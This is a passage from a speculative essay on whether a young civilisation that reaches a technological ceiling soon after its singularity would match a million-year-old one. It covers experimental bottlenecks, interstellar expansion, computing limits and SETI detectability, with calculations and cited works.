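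That seems to be what age equivalence requires, but speed alone doesn't make two civilisations equal. The older one could run simulations at the same rate, and after a million years it would have done a hundred billion years of thinking. They would match only if the remaining questions ran out during the first million.

Spigler also accepts that the simulated researchers would always depend on the outside world for maintenance, manufacturing and experimental data, and that this may limit the speed-up. He suggests alternating between fast work inside the simulation and slow tests outside it. But if each round includes a month-long outside test, ten years allow at most 120 rounds, however fast the researchers think.

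Simulation works best where scientists already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to apply them. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best example so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce what it did in one year. However, AlphaFold was trained on shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and it mainly predicts a protein's final shape, not everything the protein does in a living body. Scientists can use a simulation to work out the consequences of the laws built into it, which probably covers a great deal of engineering, but not to discover that one of those laws is wrong.

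### Parallel and better-planned experiments

A civilisation could also run many experiments at once. This works very well for detecting rare events. If protons decay at all, they last at least 10^34 years on average, so physicists watch tens of thousands of tonnes of water, which contain so many protons that a few might decay within a year. Parallel testing also suits a search through many independent designs.

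Parallel work doesn't speed up a slow process. Studying a thousand patients for a year helps researchers measure how common a side effect is, but not what happens after twenty years. Even where parallel work helps, researchers duplicate one another's efforts. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a hundred times as much research effort over a year speeds up progress only about thirtyfold.

They also suggest that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most informative ones and analysing the results. AI could probably learn much more from each experiment than people do now, since researchers often don't use all the information in their data. But a civilisation can make this gain only once. If it learns ten times as much from every experiment, its research goes ten times as fast and stays at that speed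 until it can run more experiments.

Some delays exist only by convention. In 2020, advisers to American regulators met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine results almost a month after the company announced them, possibly because such meetings require at least 15 days' notice. A civilisation could drop rules like that quickly, though it might have good reasons to keep some of them.

### Small machines that copy themselves

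Construction is probably the easiest bottleneck to relieve, because machines could build more machines. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then replace the workers and copy themselves about once a year, using roughly today's physical technology. Eventually, very small machines could copy themselves in days or weeks. A guest on Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth* separately estimates a doubling time of about a year, which supports the second stage. He uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free.

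The evidence for the final stage comes partly from biology. One reader of *The industrial explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and suggests growing large working robots from similar small units. Living things show that physics allows fast copying from simple ingredients, but the flies need someone to supply their food, and their speed may not be compatible with making precise instruments or chips.

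If such machines existed, energy use and construction could grow much faster. At a doubling time of two weeks, the 44 doublings from humanity's present energy use to the output of the Sun would take less than two years, as long as materials and transport kept up. But a civilisation has to invent the machines first. If directing human workers took three years and the robot factories another three, only four years of the decade would be left for everything that depends on the small machines.

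Faster building also doesn't speed up the slow experiments. This isn't a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse, because they are predicting average progress. They point out that even if medicine and particle physics stood still, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up a century's worth. The same defence doesn't work for age equivalence, because a civilisation hasn't reached the ceiling until its slowest important field has. Ten years after its singularity, a civilisation might have nearly perfect algorithms but still be building its second or third great particle accelerator. It would have hardly any data on whether a treatment lets people live to 200, while a civilisation a million years past its own singularity would have had the answer for most of that time.

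## Would a ten-year-old civilisation at the ceiling equal a million-year-old one?

Suppose technology has a ceiling and a civilisation reaches it within ten years of its singularity. That civilisation can then build every machine that a million-year-old one can. But the older civilisation has had 100,000 times as long to gather materials, build the machines and run them.

### A dozen stars or a hundred billion

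A civilisation spreading from Earth can't travel faster than light, so in ten years it can reach only the dozen or so stars within ten light years, counting the Sun. At light speed, a million years is long enough to reach every star in the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion. The table also includes two slower speeds: about half the speed of light, which Hanson expects of the fastest-expanding civilisations, and a thousandth of the speed of light, at which Corbet's probes travel.

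| Speed of expansion | Stars reached in 10 years | Stars reached in a million years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed of light | about 12 | at least 100 billion | 8 billion or more |
| half the speed of light | 4 | at least 100 billion | 25 billion or more |
| a thousandth of the speed of light | 1 | roughly 10 million | roughly 10 million |

A civilisation also needs time to build at a star after reaching it. At half the speed of light, a ship takes about eight and a half years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, which leaves a ten-year-old civilisation 18 months to build anything there. In practice the younger civilisation can use only one star, while an older one that has filled the Galaxy can use about 100 billion.

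Both civilisations get the same work out of each joule, so the older one, with roughly 100 billion times as much energy, can do roughly 100 billion times as much computing. A shared ceiling makes it harder for the younger one to overcome this disadvantage. A small country today can sometimes defeat a large one because it has better weapons, but the younger civilisation would need machines 100 billion times as efficient as its rival's, which can't exist if both already have the best machines possible.

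In a war, distance would reduce the older civilisation's advantage. In his post on alien wars in *Our Future*, Hanson argues that whoever has more military resources near the point of conflict will usually win. He thinks moving them faster than about 2% of the speed of light may take enormous resources. At that speed, the older civilisation could spend a thousand years gathering resources from the roughly one hundred stars within 20 light years of the conflict. The younger civilisation would face odds of a hundred to one instead of 100 billion to one, but would probably still lose.

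Defenders may have other advantages. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Rob Wiblin presented an analysis by AI researcher Beren Millidge, who concludes that wars between galaxies strongly favour the defender. But the defender must first scatter its people and machines among a huge number of moving habitats, because a distant laser can only hit a target whose future position is predictable. Planets are very predictable, and a civilisation with only ten years of advanced technology would have had little time to move away from them.

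The older civilisation has had more time to expand, but it may not have wanted to. If it stayed around its first star, the two could have similar resources as well as the same technology.

### What does a million years of computing buy?

Extra computing helps much more with some problems than with others. If you search for the best design by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, each added choice doubles the number of combinations.

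Suppose the younger civilisation uses the Sun's whole output for ten years, and each trial takes Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature. The younger civilisation can then make about 4 × 10^55 trials, enough for 185 variables. Running the same computers for a million years gives 100,000 times as many trials, or 16.6 doublings, which adds about 17 variables. Using 100 billion stars instead of one gives another 36.5 doublings, or about 37 more variables. With both advantages, the older civilisation can handle about 238 variables.

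The older civilisation gains far more when the number of steps needed grows slowly with the size of the problem. In the standard school method for solving simultaneous equations, the number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of equations. With 100,000 times as long to run, a computer can solve a system about 46 times as large.

| How the cost grows | Gain from the extra time | Gain from the extra time and hardware |
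|---|---|---|
| doubles with each added variable | about 17 more variables | about 53 more variables |
| as the cube of the problem's size | 46 times larger | about 215,000 times larger |
| in proportion to the problem's size | 100,000 times larger | 10^16 times larger |

The last column is optimistic for problems whose parts depend on one another, because messages take a long time to cross the Galaxy. An exhaustive search avoids this delay, since each star can test its share of the combinations independently.

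The first row supports the view that the two civilisations would be equal. Computer scientists suspect, though they haven't proved it, that for many problems in scheduling and design, the computing time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If they're right, a million years and a whole galaxy would increase the size of the problems a civilisation could solve by surprisingly little. The other rows count against equality, because the older civilisation could run far larger simulations than the younger one could. It could also support 100 billion times as many minds, which is an important difference even if none of them could solve a harder problem.

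A better algorithm can matter more than age. If the younger civilisation had a search algorithm whose number of steps grew by a factor of 1.5 with each added variable, instead of 2, it could handle about 316 variables with its original ten years and one star. The older civilisation can handle 238 by trying every combination. The comparison therefore depends on whether the ceiling applies to software as well as hardware.

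### The same machines, used differently

Vinding compares civilisations at the ceiling to people who all own the same model of perfect phone. These people can still differ in how many phones they have and what is running on them. Civilisations might likewise differ in their algorithms and knowledge, and their goals and values might differ or keep changing.

Vinding expects hardware to converge because engineers everywhere face the same physical constraints. Similarly, eyes evolved several times independently, and people in different parts of the world separately invented farming, cities and writing. If algorithms don't converge too, the older civilisation might still have better ones, because it has had far longer to find them.

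Age is more likely to be an advantage in stored information. Even the best possible probe has limited memory, so its makers must choose what to store, and Vinding expects them to choose whatever is most useful for its task. An older civilisation has had more time to learn what is useful and to exchange messages with distant neighbours. In ten years, a civilisation can get a reply only from the nearest stars, whereas in a million years it can exchange messages with any part of the Galaxy several times.

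Its knowledge of other civilisations could be especially valuable. Vinding argues that once hardware has reached its limit, the greatest threat to a powerful civilisation will probably come from another one with equally good technology. It can guess what machines the other has, because they are the best possible, but not the other's values, institutions or ways of making decisions. Hanson similarly expects expanding civilisations to devote substantial resources to studying the smaller ones they meet, as evidence of what rival expanders may be like.

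There is no obvious reason for a civilisation's values to improve with age. Vinding points out that computing power has risen steadily for decades, while it is much less clear that human values and institutions have moved in any particular direction. People with a wide range of values have reason to want better computers, so pressure for better hardware doesn't push them towards the same values.

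However, a civilisation's age is evidence of its stability. A civilisation with a 1% chance of collapsing each century would have about a 2 in 10^44 chance of lasting a million years. The risk would have to be about 0.007% a century for it to have an even chance. A million-year-old civilisation has therefore almost certainly had very stable institutions or faced unusually few dangers, whereas a ten-year-old one might destroy itself the following year.

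### Would the older civilisation allow a rival?

Vinding makes the most direct case for equality, arguing that technology has an upper limit, so a young civilisation that reaches it could become competitive with an old one, wherever its technology came from. This seems right for two machines of the same size. For whole civilisations, equality depends on how much territory the older one has. With equally good ships, the younger one may take a large share of the Galaxy if it is still largely empty, but there is little left to take if the older one already occupies the neighbouring stars.

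This possibility gives the older civilisation a reason to keep the younger one from catching up. In *From AI to distant probes*, Vinding imagines that our descendants send out probes to study life elsewhere. The probes pay most attention to civilisations nearing the best possible technology, and eventually stop them from reaching it. He considers such a scenario perhaps 1 to 10 per cent likely, and argues that we should then take seriously the possibility that someone else's probes are watching us.

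If a civilisation needs only ten years to get from the singularity to the ceiling, an older civilisation can respond in time only from within five light years. From six light years away, it would see the singularity six years late, and even a laser beam would take another six years to arrive. By then the younger civilisation would have been at the ceiling for two years. A distant civilisation would have to place probes within five light years in advance or intervene before the singularity began. Fast progress makes a young civilisation harder to stop from a distance, but it also gives a cautious neighbour a reason to act sooner.

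### Loud, quiet and stagnant civilisations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilisations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which fail to do at least one of these things. Loud civilisations would prevent others like us from arising in their territory, which could explain why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe. Hanson and colleagues estimate from their model that loud civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in about 200 million to two billion years.

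Hanson expects abilities to be "terribly unequal" when a loud civilisation meets a quiet one, so he sees little occasion for a war between them. Even with equal technology, a loud civilisation would overwhelm a civilisation with one star, because in the model a loud civilisation eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

When two loud civilisations meet, however, both are probably near the limits of technology. Hanson thinks the winner of each local fight could depend on size, resources, internal cooperation and local geography, and hardly at all on which civilisation it belongs to. One side could be 100 million years older and have no advantage at the border, because most of its resources would be too far away to help. Hanson's nightmare is that those resources might be easy to move. Civilisations might then tax their interiors heavily to arm their borders, out of fear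 of neighbours they had not yet met.

In this model, a young civilisation and a million-year-old neighbour would rarely share a galaxy. Moore (2022), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a review of the paper by Hanson and colleagues, explains that if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, fewer than about one in ten million can ever become loud for even one other to be active in our galaxy now. This figure also depends on the model's explanation for our early arrival, so it is not a measurement of how many civilisations exist.

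Some old civilisations may have stopped growing. In an essay on the website Centauri Dreams, J. N. Nielsen considers "stagnant supercivilizations", which are very old, large and powerful but have reached a plateau. He compares a galaxy to an ecosystem that can support only so many animals. A civilisation's growth would follow an S-curve, levelling off once it was using the available matter and energy. He also quotes a different explanation from Carl Sagan and William Newman, who suggested that immortal beings would become too cautious to travel between the stars. Such a society might never fill its galaxy, and a young civilisation could outgrow it.

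Nielsen doubts that a civilisation built on science could remain stagnant if it kept acquiring new knowledge. Even if it never left its own planetary system, it could make other planets habitable and watch life, intelligence and civilisation develop there. Only an old civilisation could learn this way, but a million years is too short for most of the process, which took about four billion years on Earth. The civilisation might also learn a great deal about biology and history without becoming able to build a better engine.

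### What would equal technology change in the search for aliens?

Astronomers who search for alien technology usually expect to find a civilisation older than ours, because the average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about 2.5 billion years older than Earth (*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, 2026).

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) argue in *Contact Inequality* that we are more likely to find long-lived civilisations because they exist for longer, just as very old trees make up a larger share of the trees standing in a forest than of all the trees that ever grew there. If civilisations' lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the ones we detect will last twice as long on average as civilisations in general.

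Kipping and colleagues also treat age as a rough guide to technological development. If age equivalence holds, their argument about age still works, but age stops being a useful guide to technology soon after the singularity. If we learned that a civilisation was a billion years old rather than a thousand, we would know little more about how good its machines were, though we might know a lot more about how many it had.

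Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, draws a different conclusion from rapid progress. He argues that we can detect a civilisation only while its technology is advanced enough to be visible across interstellar distances but not so advanced that it relies on methods we can't observe. If its technological level K grows exponentially at a rate α, this window lasts

τ = (1/α) · ln(K_max/K_min)

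where K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest levels we can detect. Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between them. The window is then about 2,000 years if technology doubles every century and about 100 years if it doubles every five years. When α is at least 1 a year, which means doubling in about eight months or less, the window is under 20 years. A much wider range makes little difference, because the formula uses its logarithm.

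Garrett puts this window into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations from the rate of star formation, a series of fractions and how long civilisations stay detectable. With optimistic values for the fractions, the number is about 0.01 times the window in years. A window of 100–200 years gives one or two detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, and a window of 20 years gives 0.2. He therefore suggests that the Galaxy could contain many advanced civilisations that we can't see.

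A ceiling matters because his formula assumes that technology keeps growing until it passes K_max. If the ceiling is higher than K_max, the window is as short as he says, and afterwards all civilisations remain equally hard to detect. If the ceiling is lower, a civilisation never leaves the window. With the same optimistic fractions and a lifetime of a million years, there would then be about 10,000 detectable civilisations in the Galaxy instead of 0.2. Since astronomers have found none, either the ceiling isn't that low, or civilisations are rarer, shorter-lived or quieter than this calculation assumes.

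The formula also bases detectability on technological level alone, although a civilisation can partly choose how detectable it is. Earth's radio emissions fit Garrett's account, since billions of weak digital devices have replaced a few powerful broadcast transmitters. But he accepts that an advanced civilisation might build stronger beacons than ours if it wanted others to find it.

*SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) quotes Sagan's 1973 warning that more advanced civilisations will have "technologies and laws of nature currently inaccessible to us". Sagan suggested that a civilisation might become undetectable once it was about a thousand years ahead. If civilisations reach the ceiling in ten years, they could become undetectable much sooner, but they would not become any stranger after that. Studying the physical limits of machines might then help us recognise the technology of civilisations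 of any age.

An essay in Big Think gives a similar reason to doubt that alien technology must look like magic. Airliners are no faster than they were in 1962, and our ancestors used much the same sharpened stones for half a million years. The essay suggests that the known laws of physics may allow rockets, fusion power and better materials, but never faster-than-light travel or control of gravity. However, the stone tools are a poor example of a limit, because toolmakers separated by hundreds of thousands of years had nearly the same technology while still far below the ceiling. Finding two alien civilisations with the same machines therefore wouldn't show that no better machines were possible.

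Garrett recommends looking for signs that last much longer than any one technology, such as the waste heat from structures that collect a star's light. This advice would be more attractive if old and young civilisations had equal technology, because the heat depends on how much energy a civilisation uses, and that can still differ greatly with age. With the same collectors, a civilisation spread across a billion stars would give off roughly a billion times as much heat as one using a single star. This works only if old civilisations use energy on that scale. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space while producing much weaker signs, so not seeing a galaxy-wide civilisation doesn't mean nobody has expanded.

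### Kilogram for kilogram

The case for equality is strongest for individual machines. If both civilisations are at the ceiling and their software has converged, a probe from the younger one should be as fast, tough and capable as one of the same mass and power from the older. The civilisations as wholes are equal only in comparisons that don't depend on how many machines they have, what they have learned or what they want.

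Whole civilisations could become more equal later, because one that never leaves its galaxy eventually runs out of new stars to acquire. Travelling from Earth to the far side of the Galaxy at half the speed of light takes about 150,000 years, plus any stops. If a million-year-old civilisation and a ten-million-year-old one have each filled galaxies of similar size, they could have similar resources as well as the same technology. They would then be far more equal than civilisations aged ten years and a million.
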